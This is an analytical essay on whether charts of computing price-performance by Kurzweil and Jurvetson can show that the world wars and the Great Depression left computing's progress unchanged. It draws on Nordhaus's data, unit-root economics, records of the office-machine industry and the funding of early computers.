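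The researchers then compared this smooth power curve with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a two-piece exponential, which has one growth rate before a break and another after it. They scored each model on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-piece exponential scored better than the power curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the power curve in four. But the differences were so small that Nagy and colleagues concluded they could not reject either a smooth curve or a break, and they declined to interpret their break dates as technological revolutions.

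This is the best statistical support for the view that the war had no unusual effect on progress, but it is inconclusive. It also isn't independent of the earlier charts, because much of the data on calculation in the database behind it came from Moravec, according to AI Impacts.

The post-war years also fit the smooth curve poorly. If growth had accelerated smoothly, the doubling time would have kept shrinking after 1945. The table compares the doubling times implied by the formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay with those from Nordhaus's regression.

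| Year | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus's regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 2.8 years | 115 years |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1960 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1970 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1980 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1990 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |

In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time falls sharply around the war, lengthens over the next few decades, and then shortens sharply after 1985. He places the slowest progress in the 1970s, although the estimate behind this covers 1975 to 1985. The 1985 acceleration is well within the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the 1975 slowdown just misses it. Nordhaus couldn't work out what caused the slowdown or exactly when it began. Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar slow period in a separate analysis, summarised by AI Impacts. This is only partial confirmation, because they used a compilation of data by John McCallum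 that Nordhaus also used.

### Does an upward break help the advocates?

Kurzweil's defenders could reply that this break is consistent with their view, because computing sped up and the law of accelerating returns is a claim about acceleration. A heading in Kurzweil's essay reads "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace", and the 1940s look like an example, since mechanical calculators had stopped getting much better and electronics took over. Nordhaus's figures fit this account reasonably well, except that the old technology seems to have stagnated for decades before the new one arrived.

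The reply is a good defence of the idea that computing progresses quickly in the long run. It doesn't defend the claim that the war left the trend unchanged, because the annual rate of improvement rose from less than 3% to 45% at about that time. Moravec had also seen this change of pace in his own chart. Jurvetson's more cautious claim about the long-term trajectory also fails if the growth rate changed this much and never returned to its old level.

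Advocates could still argue that the timing was a coincidence. Nordhaus links the break to the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers, which might have come in the 1940s even without the war. If so, the war had no effect, but the Depression and the First World War are then weak evidence that progress withstands such shocks, because there was hardly any progress to interrupt. The rapid growth that people want to extrapolate began around 1945, and there has not been another world war or Great Depression since.

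If the timing was not a coincidence, the war raised the growth rate of computing for decades. That would mean events outside the industry can change the trend.

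## Could the chart show a halt if there had been one?

Probably not, if the halt lasted five years and came in the 1930s. Suppose that price-performance doubles every three years, the rate Kurzweil gives for 1910 to 1950. It then stops improving for five years and afterwards resumes at the old rate. The halt costs five-thirds of a doubling:

2^(5/3) ≈ 3.2

From then on, a dollar buys a little less than a third of the computing it would otherwise have bought. This is a serious loss for anyone who needs a computer, but it is only half an order of magnitude. Jurvetson puts the total improvement on the latest version of his chart, from December 2024, at 21 orders of magnitude over 128 years, so the loss is 2.4% of the chart's height. On a print 20 centimetres tall, the line would run about five millimetres lower, and the chart doesn't show where it would have run without the halt.

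The size of the loss depends on how fast computing was improving beforehand. In the table below, the doubling time of seven years is the longest of the pre-war ones fitted earlier to Kurzweil's machines, and the doubling time of a year and a half is Nordhaus's figure for the decade after 1945.

| Doubling time | Loss from a five-year halt | Share of chart's height | Loss from a ten-year halt | Share of chart's height |
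|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.6-fold | 1.0% | 2.7-fold | 2.0% |
| 3 years | 3.2-fold | 2.4% | 10-fold | 4.8% |
| 1.5 years | 10-fold | 4.8% | 100-fold | 9.6% |

A slump that halved the rate of improvement for ten years would cost as much as a complete halt for five.

Measurement error makes a halt even harder to detect. Nordhaus reports that estimates of an early machine's performance differ by up to a factor of three. If the true figure lies midway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale, each machine's rating could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, and a comparison of two machines by a factor of three. At a three-year doubling time, uninterrupted progress from 1929 to 1939 gives a tenfold gain, which might be measured as anything from 3.4-fold to 30-fold. A five-year halt would reduce the true gain to 3.2-fold, which might be measured as anything from 1.1-fold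 to 9.5-fold.

A measured gain between 3.4-fold and 9.5-fold therefore fits both histories. The sevenfold gain in Moravec's table, from the Burroughs of 1929 to the Zuse-2 of 1939, falls in this range. More machines would help, because their errors would partly cancel, but the two lists have only one machine from between 1929 and 1939.

The loss looks more important when measured in years. If growth resumes at its old rate, every later level of price-performance arrives five years late, so the machines due in 1960 appear in 1965. The delay would shrink if growth later sped up for unrelated reasons. Once price-performance doubles every year, a 3.2-fold shortfall amounts to a delay of 20 months. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* forecasts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of a brain in 2023. By then, on Kurzweil's double exponential curve, the shortfall would amount to a delay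 of about 18 months. But if engineers need better machines before they can speed up growth, the halt also postpones the acceleration, and the delay remains five years.

### Does lost progress come back?

The example assumes that computing resumes from where it stopped. Kurzweil assumes something different about the economy, which he says "snaps back" to where it would have been. Both kinds of series can look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write them as follows, where y is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t and μ is its average yearly change:

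Return to trend: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The terms e and n are random shocks. In the return-to-trend equation, a shock affects only the year in which it occurs, and the next year's cost is back near the trend line. In the random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the cost depends on the sum of all the shocks so far, and a loss is permanent unless later favorable shocks offset it.

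Here is the same five-year halt under each assumption, starting from a price-performance of 1 in 1929:

| Year | No halt | Halt, then return to trend by 1939 | Halt, then normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1934 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1939 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1949 | 102 | 102 | 32 |
| 1959 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 323 |

To get back to the line by 1939, computing has to improve tenfold in five years, a doubling every 18 months. So a return to trend requires unusually fast progress, and something has to cause it. Jurvetson suggested one possibility in his 2009 talk, which Stanford eCorner transcribed. He said university laboratories were booming despite the recession and companies might have "pent-up disruption" to release when they finally brought out new products. If research continues while sales collapse, a burst of improvement afterwards is plausible.

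Kurzweil's equations contain no burst of catch-up growth after a halt. In his appendix, computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If work stops for five years, W stays where it is. When work resumes, W grows at its usual percentage rate and never catches up to where it would have been without the halt. The percentage gap is also permanent in the version that adds growing resources. The equations don't explain his separate remark about the economy snapping back.

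### What economists found about the Great Crash

Economists have argued for decades about which description fits national economies. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested a range of American series for a unit root, the property that makes shocks to a random walk permanent. In such a test, the researcher assumes that a series has a unit root and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. For most of the series they were not, which suggested that a recession could lower output permanently.

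Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion for most of the same series, but only after allowing for a one-time drop in the level of the trend at the 1929 crash. The remaining fluctuations then returned to trend. He concluded that the only shocks with persistent effects were the 1929 crash and, in a separate post-war series, the 1973 oil price shock.

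This weakens the claim that the economy returned to its earlier path after the Depression. Perron's results suggest that the effects of ordinary recessions fade, but he treats the Great Crash as an exception. If the random-walk view is right instead, shocks in general have lasting effects.

Later papers challenged both results. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the two shocks as breaks with dates fixed in advance. DeJong and Whiteman, in *Reconsidering 'trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series'*, found that many of the series look like random walks only if one assumes from the outset that a return to trend is very unlikely. With a more open starting assumption, the data generally favoured a return to trend. These economists had yearly figures for output and employment, but nobody has a comparable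 yearly series for the price of calculation in the 1930s.

### What the costs of other technologies suggest

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on technology costs. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including memory chips, solar panels, chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Then they pretended to be at various dates in the past, estimated each technology's rate of improvement from its five most recent yearly changes, and forecast its cost up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

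If shocks accumulate, forecasts should get worse with distance in a particular way. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from misjudging the average rate of improvement. The actual errors grew in roughly this pattern. The random walk also forecast better on average than a line fitted to the data, especially over short periods.

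They also found that one bad year tends to lead to another. In the version of the model that best matched the forecast errors, 63% of each shock repeats the following year. A setback that initially raises a technology's cost by 10% therefore raises it by about 17% in total, and the increase doesn't fade.

So the cost data favour permanent losses, with some reservations. Many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years, too short for a unit root test to be useful, so the evidence comes from forecasting performance. The study's hardware consists of transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes, none of which existed before the Second World War, and mechanical calculators may have behaved differently.

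A halt could plausibly cause permanent losses if production itself leads to improvements. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied American military production in the Second World War and found that production experience and outside technological progress lowered costs in roughly similar proportions. If calculators were similar, a factory that stood idle for five years would have missed the improvements that come from production, though it could still have adopted advances made elsewhere.

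Ordinary variation would also make an old loss hard to identify. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly change in the logarithm of transistor cost has a standard deviation of 0.24. If the shocks are independent, they add up over 25 years to a typical deviation of 0.24 × √25 = 1.2, a factor of 3.3 from the original line. A five-year halt at a three-year doubling time would leave a gap of almost the same size. Someone looking back after 25 years couldn't tell from the size of the gap whether there had been a halt or just a run of poor years.

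But a halt would be easy to spot in good yearly data. Transistor costs fell so fast that five years without progress would leave them twelve times higher than expected, while the usual variation over five years is a factor of 1.7. A halt would be hard to spot only in the early part of Kurzweil's chart, where growth was slow and there are few machines.

To show that slowing computing would achieve nothing, the inevitability argument needs progress to return to its earlier trend after a shock. In a random walk with drift, a shock leaves the average rate of improvement unchanged, but the lost progress is not made up. Advocates could rely on the rate alone, with some support from Farmer and Lafond, who found long-term trends consistent enough to forecast despite occasional breaks. But a steady long-term rate, though useful to a business planning its next product, is compatible with a war, a depression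 or a law that delays every later computer by five years.

### Why the best machine can hide a slump

Jurvetson plots only frontier machines. He writes that there are "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. He says Nvidia replaced Intel at the frontier without interrupting the trend. Kurzweil likewise labels his 2024 chart "Best achieved price-performance".

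This is a sensible way to measure what the best available machine can do, but it makes the industry look more stable than it is. Suppose three companies each double the price-performance of their machines every three years, with each company a year behind the next. If the leader goes bankrupt, the best available price-performance stays flat for a year, until the second company reaches the leader's old level, and then grows at the same rate as before. The permanent loss is one year of progress, a factor of 1.26, which is too small to see on the chart. If all three companies stop improving their machines for five years, the best available price-performance stays flat for five years.

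With more companies, the frontier is even less likely to stop, provided that they stall independently. If ten companies each have an even chance of stalling, the chance that all ten stall is about one in a thousand. In a worldwide slump they no longer stall independently, because they lose customers and credit at the same time. A smooth frontier is therefore good evidence that computing can survive the failure of a company, or the ruin of one country's industry while others keep working, but little evidence that it can survive a shock that reaches every producer. Likewise, the chart could stay smooth if one country restricted computing, but that would not show what would happen if every country did.

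A halt would also appear on a chart of this kind as a gap between points. A machine doesn't become slower when its maker closes, so unless prices change, the frontier stays level instead of falling. If nobody releases a better machine, there is no new point to plot. The gap looks the same as missing data, and a line drawn from one point to the next crosses it with a steady upward slope.

### What the chart can rule out

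The wars and the Depression did not halt the growth of computing for as long as a generation. In Moravec's figures, price-performance rose about 42,000-fold from the National-Ellis calculator of 1928 to the IBM 7090 of 1959. Even if the 1928 rating were three times too low and the 1959 rating three times too high, the gain would be more than 4,000-fold. The chart also rules out a lasting fall in the growth rate, because growth was much faster after 1945 than before.

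The chart is less useful for detecting a long stall that ended when electronics arrived. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises nearly 400-fold between 1919 and 1943, but the best computing power per dollar of purchase price on Nordhaus's 2002 list stayed flat until Colossus.

After 1945 the chart is much better evidence. It has many more machines, and growth was so fast that a five-year halt would have put computing behind by a factor of ten. No post-war recession caused a loss anywhere near that large. Smaller slowdowns are harder to exclude. Nordhaus found a possible slowdown between 1975 and 1985, which adds up to a 4.3-fold loss compared with growth at the previous decade's rate. That is more than the hypothetical halt in the 1930s would have caused. The following decade more than made up the difference. This could have been a return to trend, but a random walk can also produce a very good decade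 after a poor one.

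## What did the wars and the Depression do to the makers of calculating machines?

Kurzweil and Moravec plot few machines from 1914 to 1945, so sales figures, payrolls, patents and government contracts are better evidence of what the two wars and the Depression did to the industry. These records show that the effects were considerable, although they don't measure price-performance directly.

### The First World War

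Sales of adding machines rose steeply before 1914. Burroughs, the leading American maker, sold 286 machines in 1895 and 15,763 in 1909, according to the Early Office Museum's *Adding and Listing Machines*. The war did not reverse this growth. Nordhaus estimates that average production of calculating devices rose from 12,000 a year in 1901–1910 to 78,000 a year in 1911–1920.

A ten-year total can hide a bad war, however. Suppose the makers had produced 78,000 machines in each of eight years and none at all in 1917 and 1918, when the United States was fighting. The decade's total would still have been 624,000, five times that of the decade before. At least one firm did stop. The Duco Adding Machine Company of St. Louis suspended production during the war and returned to the market in 1918. (The museum's page puts this in World War II, an obvious slip.)

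Governments bought some of the machines. *Tabulating Machines* reports that the American army used punched-card equipment to track its inventory and to keep medical and psychological records on soldiers. Dalton, a smaller rival of Burroughs, advertised in 1918 that the government used 2,000 of its adding machines in peacetime, and in 1919 that the government had more than 3,000. Even if the government owned ten times as many machines of other makes, the total would be about 33,000, or 4% of the decade's production. Taxes may have created more demand than the army did. The United States introduced a permanent income tax in 1913 and taxed wartime profits heavily from 1917, so businesses had to document what they earned, but nobody knows how many machines they bought to do it.

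Adding machines also became cheaper in real terms. Dalton's machine cost $125 to $150 in 1915 and $100 in 1926, while American consumer prices rose by about three-quarters, mostly during the war and just after it. In constant dollars the price fell by more than half, which would count as a doubling of price-performance in about ten years even if the machine was no faster. Dalton presumably paid more for labor and materials too, so it must have produced more efficiently or accepted a thinner margin. The full cost of a calculation probably changed much less, because most of it was the operator's pay.

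The First World War did not stop sales from growing and may have helped them, but government purchases were too small to explain the boom. There is no good evidence that the war sped up or slowed technical progress.

### The slump in office machines

After 1929 the market for office machines collapsed. Worldwide consumption in 1932 was 60% below its earlier level, according to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Importing countries made matters worse by imposing duties of 25% or 50% on the machines. National Cash Register (NCR), the second-largest office-machine firm in the world, had made 45% of its sales abroad. It cut its workforce from 8,600 to 3,500, and its share price fell from $165 in 1928 to $6.79 in 1932. Its sales were $49 million in 1928 and still only $37 million in 1938.

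IBM's sales roughly doubled over the same ten years, from under $20 million to nearly $40 million, and it became the largest firm in the industry. It was already the most profitable of the big makers at the start of the slump. Time's *Rand in Command* gives IBM's 1930 earnings as $7.4 million, compared with $3.6 million for NCR.

The main difference was that IBM rented out its machines instead of selling them. Suppose two companies each place 1,000 new machines a year, each machine lasts ten years, and orders then fall by 60%. The company that sells its machines loses 60% of its revenue at once. The company that rents them has 10,000 in use. Over the year, customers return 1,000 worn-out machines and take 400 new ones, so its rental income falls by only 6%. In the actual slump, very few customers gave up their machines. They also had to keep buying punched cards, which IBM sold for $1.40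 a thousand and which made up 30% of its revenue. Until an antitrust suit in 1936, IBM required its customers to use only its own cards.

Thomas Watson, IBM's president, kept the factories building machines that nobody had ordered. CIO Insight's *Technology in Troubled Times*, drawing on a biography of Watson, reports that he raised production capacity by a third between 1929 and 1932. In 1932 he also committed almost 6% of a year's revenue to a research laboratory. Sources disagree about how risky this was. CIO Insight says the spending nearly killed the company, whereas the column in Communications of the ACM describes IBM's income as practically recession-proof. IBM says it maintained staff levels, but the IEEE Computer Society says the company's success came after a wave of layoffs in 1932.

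Then the government created a customer for the stockpile. The Social Security Act of 1935 set up pensions funded by a tax on wages, which required an account for every worker. IBM's *The birth of Social Security* puts the number of workers at 27 million and dates the company's contract to September 1936. No other firm had enough machines ready. The Computer History Museum's *A Bookkeeping Bonanza!* points out that IBM had them partly because the Depression had left it with a backlog of equipment.

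The law also required 3.5 million employers to file new reports, and within months thousands of IBM's customers were asking for help with their payrolls. IBM's revenue grew by 81% between 1935 and 1939. Some of that growth came from public spending and some from private spending that the law had made necessary.

The contract led to at least one new machine, IBM's 077 collator, which compared two stacks of cards and merged them at 240 to 480 cards a minute. Clerks had to combine cards from employers all over the country into a single file, and sorting millions of them together was impractical. H. J. MacDonald, who led IBM's bid, later said the company couldn't have done a decent job without the collator. But a collator doesn't add or multiply, so it would not appear on a chart of calculations per second.

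IBM, the one maker that still had plenty of money, kept developing machines during the slump. It brought out other products, including a punch that could multiply and, in 1934, the Type 405 accounting machine. None of this shows that calculation got cheaper, and IBM, with about four-fifths of the punched-card market, was under little pressure to cut the rents on its machines.

### Where invention went in the 1930s

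The economic historian Alexander Field made the best-known argument that technology flourished in the Depression. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) measured growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the American private economy outside farming, multifactor productivity grew by 2.02% a year from 1919 to 1929, by 2.31% from 1929 to 1941, and by only 1.29% from 1941 to 1948. In total, it rose by about 32% over the Depression and its aftermath, and by about 9% over the war and demobilisation.

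The result depends heavily on where the period ends. The economist John Kendrick, whose data Field used, had stopped at 1937 and found slower growth in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Field objects that productivity usually looks worse when an economy runs below capacity, and that unemployment was 14.3% in 1937, compared with 3.2% in 1929. He prefers 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9%. Rearmament had begun by then, but the country had done only 2.5% of its 1941–1945 military spending. 1941 seems the better choice, although no year between the slump and the war is ideal. The economist Robert Gordon adjusted the capital figures and found the highest growth in 1950–1964 instead. Field disputes the adjustment because it assumes that the old equipment firms kept running through the slump stayed as useful as ever.

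Industrial research also grew during the Depression. American manufacturers founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928, and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. In a recent restatement, *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) gives research employment as 6,274 in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Some of the increase between 1927 and 1933 may have come at the end of the boom, but the increase from 1933 to 1940 came after it and averaged 14% a year.

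Field's evidence covers the whole economy, and his examples are mostly chemicals, railways, electric power and roads, so it doesn't show that calculators improved. But he also argues that the 1930s replenished the stock of techniques for industry to use later, and that argument fits computing well. Konrad Zuse started building his first machine in Berlin in 1936. In 1937 Howard Aiken of Harvard proposed a giant automatic calculator, and George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories wired up a relay adder at home. By 1939 John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, had a small electronic prototype. None of this prewar work had yet made calculation cheaper for anyone.

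Research was moving into large organisations, and the Depression seems to have hurried it along. Before the 1930s most American patents went to independent inventors, who typically raised money from wealthy people nearby. The adding-machine business had begun that way, with men like William Burroughs. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, studied what happened to such inventors when local finance collapsed. They assigned about 1.4 million patents from 1910 to 1949 to counties and compared counties in which at least one bank had suspended business in 1930–1933 with those in which none had. Their equation, leaving out the control variables, is:

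ln(patents) = county effect + state-and-period effect + β × (bank suspension × after 1929)

The county effect allows for places that always produced more patents than others. The state-and-period effect removes whatever happened to a whole state at once, such as a new law. β is the remaining change after 1929 in counties that had a bank suspension. For independent inventors it was a fall of 13%, so if patenting in an unaffected county ended up at 100, it ended up at about 87 in an otherwise similar county with a suspension. The gap lasted for seventy years. The two groups of counties had followed the same trend before 1930, which makes it more believable that the crisis caused the gap.

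Babina and colleagues think the loss of local finance caused most of the harm. They got similar results when they measured the crisis by the fall in farmland values, which reduced the wealth of potential backers, but not when they measured it by unemployment or retail sales.

Large firms partly filled the gap by patenting more in the harder-hit counties, especially through young and inexperienced inventors. Nationally, independent patents fell from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while company patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000, so the total dropped by a fifth. The study can't show how much of that drop the Depression caused, because it only compares some counties with others. Patent counts also don't measure progress. In the county that includes Chicago, patents fell by 29% in the 1930s, yet later inventors cited that decade's patents 34% more than those of the 1920s.

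The Depression harmed computing by reducing sales, eliminating jobs and depriving independent inventors of backers. It did not stop research, and may even have strengthened research at IBM and Bell. We still don't know whether the cost of a calculation would have fallen faster without the slump, since it was hardly falling before 1929 either.

### Who paid for the first computers

The Second World War brought governments into computing as buyers of very expensive one-off machines, though not all of the famous wartime computers were government projects.

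| Machine | Who paid | Cost | Purpose | First working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer | Iowa State College and a private grant | Under $10,000 | Solving sets of equations | 1942 |
| Harvard Mark I | Mostly IBM | $200,000 to $500,000, by various estimates | Scientific tables, then naval calculations | 1943 |
| Colossus | British Post Office | Never published | Breaking a German cipher | 1943 |
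| ENIAC | US Army | About $487,000 | Artillery firing tables | 1945 |

Watson approved the Mark I in 1939, before the United States was at war, and IBM's engineers built it from the kinds of parts they used in punched-card machines. It needed about six seconds to multiply two numbers. The Navy took it over in 1944 and used it for gunnery and ship design, and the mathematician John von Neumann ran a problem from the atomic bomb project on it.

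The British built Colossus to help break the German army command's teleprinter messages. The Germans enciphered these on a machine whose wheels could start in an enormous number of positions, and the codebreakers had to find the right ones before the message was too old to be useful. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, proposed doing this with some 1,600 vacuum tubes. Many of the codebreakers doubted that so many tubes could run together reliably, but the Post Office's research station let him go ahead. By the end of the war, ten of the machines were at work. The British government then had most of them broken up and kept the rest secret for decades, so the computer industry learned very little directly from the machine that dominates the wartime part of the chart, although a few people who had worked with it went on to build computers.

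ENIAC had much more influence. Gunners needed a table for each new gun showing how to aim it at every range, and a single table could require 3,000 trajectories. A person with a desk calculator took about twenty hours to calculate each one, so a table could take 60,000 hours, or thirty years of full-time work. In June 1943 the Army signed a contract with the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, starting with $61,700 for the first six months. ENIAC could calculate a trajectory in about thirty seconds and multiply two numbers in three thousandths of a second, about two thousand times as fast as the Mark I. It was not ready until after the war. It finally cost about a fifth less than the $600,000 that Moravec lists, so his price-performance figure for it is slightly too low.

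### What the war interrupted

Ordinary office machines did badly during the war. In 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry, restricted production for civilian customers, and the manufacturers turned to military work. IBM made rifles. NCR made armaments, bombsights and code-breaking machinery, and according to Communications of the ACM, this work finally completed its recovery from the Depression.

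The war also ended two of the most promising projects. Atanasoff left Iowa for a naval laboratory in 1942. His computer had worked except for a faulty system for storing intermediate results on cards, but his college never filed for a patent on it. In Berlin, Zuse had finished the Z3 in 1941, with some of the funding coming from a state aeronautical institute. It was the first working machine to carry out long calculations automatically under the control of a program. Allied bombs destroyed it in December 1943. Zuse got his next machine, the Z4, out of the city in early 1945 and hid it in a Bavarian village, but he had no paying customer for it until 1950. The chart shows none of this, since the Z3 would be plotted at 1941 whether or not it had survived.

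Field thinks the war set back productivity in general. Output per hour outside the munitions industries fell in 1942 and 1943, as the military took skilled workers, managers and equipment. In his 2026 article, he adds that productivity in manufacturing as a whole dropped sharply between 1941 and 1945. Manufacturers had to make unfamiliar products amid shortages of rubber, parts and labour, and most of what they learned was useless once the orders stopped.

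### What the research money left behind

Wartime research had more lasting effects than wartime production. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) follows the contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a temporary agency that paid companies and universities to work on military technology. The agency signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the American government funded the research behind nearly one patent in eight, more than five times the pre-war share.

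Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the agency had funded, then compared the clusters' patenting from 1930 to 1970. Heavily and lightly funded clusters followed the same trend until 1940. By 1970, the most heavily funded were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding. When one funded cluster had twice another's share, its patenting had on average pulled 20% ahead by 1960 and 30% ahead by 1970.

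Middlesex County, home to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its wartime radar laboratory, is the most extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to the pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

One worry about this result is that the agency may have picked places and technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their immediate military use, with little thought for post-war markets, and the matching trends before 1940 support this. They also found little sign that big orders for military equipment could explain the pattern. A harder problem is that inventors may have moved from unfunded places to funded ones, which would widen the gap between clusters without increasing invention overall. They acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish this movement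 from a real increase. They do find that American patenting in the funded fields rose relative to foreign patenting after the war, although war damage abroad may account for part of that.

Gross and Sampat do not really contradict Field, because he measures how efficiently factories worked and they measure how many patents inventors filed. Field himself lists radar and microwave technology among the war's real advances. Electronics, on which computing depended, was one of the main fields to which the agency's money shifted American invention. Several of the first post-war computers stored their data in tubes of mercury that engineers had developed for radar. The Army, not the agency, paid for ENIAC, which cost about $8 million in 2022 dollars, less than a thousandth of the agency's budget.

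### Did public money make the difference?

The Second World War very probably brought the electronic computer sooner. Atanasoff, Aiken, Stibitz and Zuse had all started without a war contract, so it seems somebody would have built one eventually, but private money had not paid for one on a useful scale. IBM spent a few hundred thousand dollars and got a machine with mechanical counters. Atanasoff used vacuum tubes but could afford only about 300, while ENIAC had around 18,000. In 1943 the Army needed calculations urgently enough to pay half a million dollars for an untried machine, and no business did. The American government went on buying computers through the Cold War.

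We can only guess how many years this saved. The few machines involved cost less than a single warship, but they may have had a large effect. At the post-war doubling time of a year and a half, bringing electronic computing forward by three years would have made every later computer four times better than it would otherwise have been at that date.

The Depression provides weaker evidence that public money mattered. IBM had income from rentals and card sales, and would probably have survived without Social Security. The Social Security Act helped IBM turn a risky stockpile into rapid growth and gave it a reason to build the collator, but the Act didn't measurably lower the cost of calculation.

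War alone was not enough to produce an electronic computer, either. Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer, an engineer, proposed to the German authorities a machine with about 2,000 vacuum tubes. According to Zuse, they rejected it because it would take about two years to build and they expected to have won the war by then.

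## What makes computing cheaper, and does it depend on spending?

In Kurzweil's own equations, progress in computing depends on how much money is spent on it. He published them in 2005, in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, to explain why growth was speeding up. If they are right, a slump that cuts spending on computing also slows its improvement, which is hard to reconcile with his later statement that the Depression had no visible effect. Economists and people in the chip industry have other explanations, and in most of these progress also depends partly on spending. But they differ greatly on how much a temporary cut would set progress back.

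### Kurzweil's equations

The appendix begins with two quantities. V is price-performance, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. As described earlier, Kurzweil makes each depend on the other:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. This version has no term for money. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow by a constant percentage every year.

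But Kurzweil thought the growth rate was itself rising, and these equations can't produce that. So he added N, the resources that society devotes to computing. Writing c for c₁c₂, the second equation becomes:

dW/dt = c × N × W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate is c × N, so it doubles or halves with spending. Kurzweil then assumes that spending (N) grows exponentially, and he calls this "the source for the second level of exponential growth". His equations contain no slumps because he assumes that spending grows smoothly.

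Suppose computing improves at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year, Nordhaus's figure for the decade after 1945. Suppose also that spending would have stayed level, but a slump halves it for five years before it recovers.

- Without the cut, price-performance after five years is e^(0.45 × 5) = 9.5 times its starting level.
- With the cut, it is e^(0.225 × 5) = 3.1 times its starting level.

Computing ends up about three times worse than it would have been, or two and a half years behind. When spending recovers, the growth rate recovers too, but the delay remains. Society would have to spend 50% more than normal for the next five years to catch up. If spending never recovered, the gap would keep widening, and twenty years after the cut, computing would be 90 times worse than if the cut had never happened.

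Kurzweil also derives accelerating growth without including money. He suggests that knowledge has a network effect, with each new piece worth more when there are more others to combine it with, and writes dW/dt = W + W ln W, which also gives a double exponential. Someone arguing that computing grows independently of the economy would do better to use this version, although Kurzweil offers no evidence for choosing it over the one with N.

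The version with N doesn't seem to fit the history of spending on computing. In the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. If rising resources explain all of that increase, N must also have risen only 3.4-fold. The appendix puts resources for computing at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would imply about $280 billion in 1900, in the same money. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers were then making some 12,000 calculating devices a year, so each would have had to account for $23 million. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold. Spending may well matter, but doubling it doesn't seem to double the growth rate.

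### Are outside causes involved?

In the same exchange as their dispute over data points, Tuomi and Kurzweil argued about whether outside forces affect the growth of computing. Tuomi said that an exponential law implies independence from such forces. He is right in the simplest case, where growth depends only on the level already reached, as in Kurzweil's first pair of equations. Kurzweil answered, "External factors are very much involved".

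The answer fits Kurzweil's second model, where N is an external factor, but it doesn't fit well with Jurvetson's view. In *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024), Jurvetson repeated that computing has compounded "exogenous to the economy". In *moores law over 125 years*, he explains the growth by saying that engineers use today's computers to improve design software and the control of manufacturing, "And so the progress continues." This explanation matches Kurzweil's first model, except that it leaves out money.

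The two men's views can be reconciled. Outside factors could drive progress and still produce a smooth line if they were themselves smooth, or if people increased their efforts whenever progress was about to slow. The line would then be steady because of what people did, and it could change if they did something else.

### A target for the chip industry

Since the 1980s, chips have improved on schedule partly because the industry had a schedule to follow. In *Moore's Law@50*, David Laws (2015), the Computer History Museum's semiconductor curator, describes Moore's 1965 forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives worldwide. Moore first wrote it as an internal document, to encourage his company's customers to design the newest chips into their computers. In 2002 Craig Barrett, the chief executive of Intel, called Moore's law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel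 buys into". He added that the company did not accept growing difficulty as an excuse for falling behind.

A shared target helps because no company makes a chip alone. The firm that designs it depends on others for lenses, chemicals, factory equipment and design software, all of which take years to develop. Each supplier has to guess several years ahead how good its product will need to be, and it helps if they all make the same guess. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out which technical problems its members had to solve, and by when.

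Firms that fell behind schedule lost sales to competitors. In the late 1970s, American makers of memory chips tried to use techniques meant for the following generation in their new 64K chip, and most of them ran late. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. A few years before, when the Americans had little foreign competition, the same delays would probably have made the whole generation of chips late.

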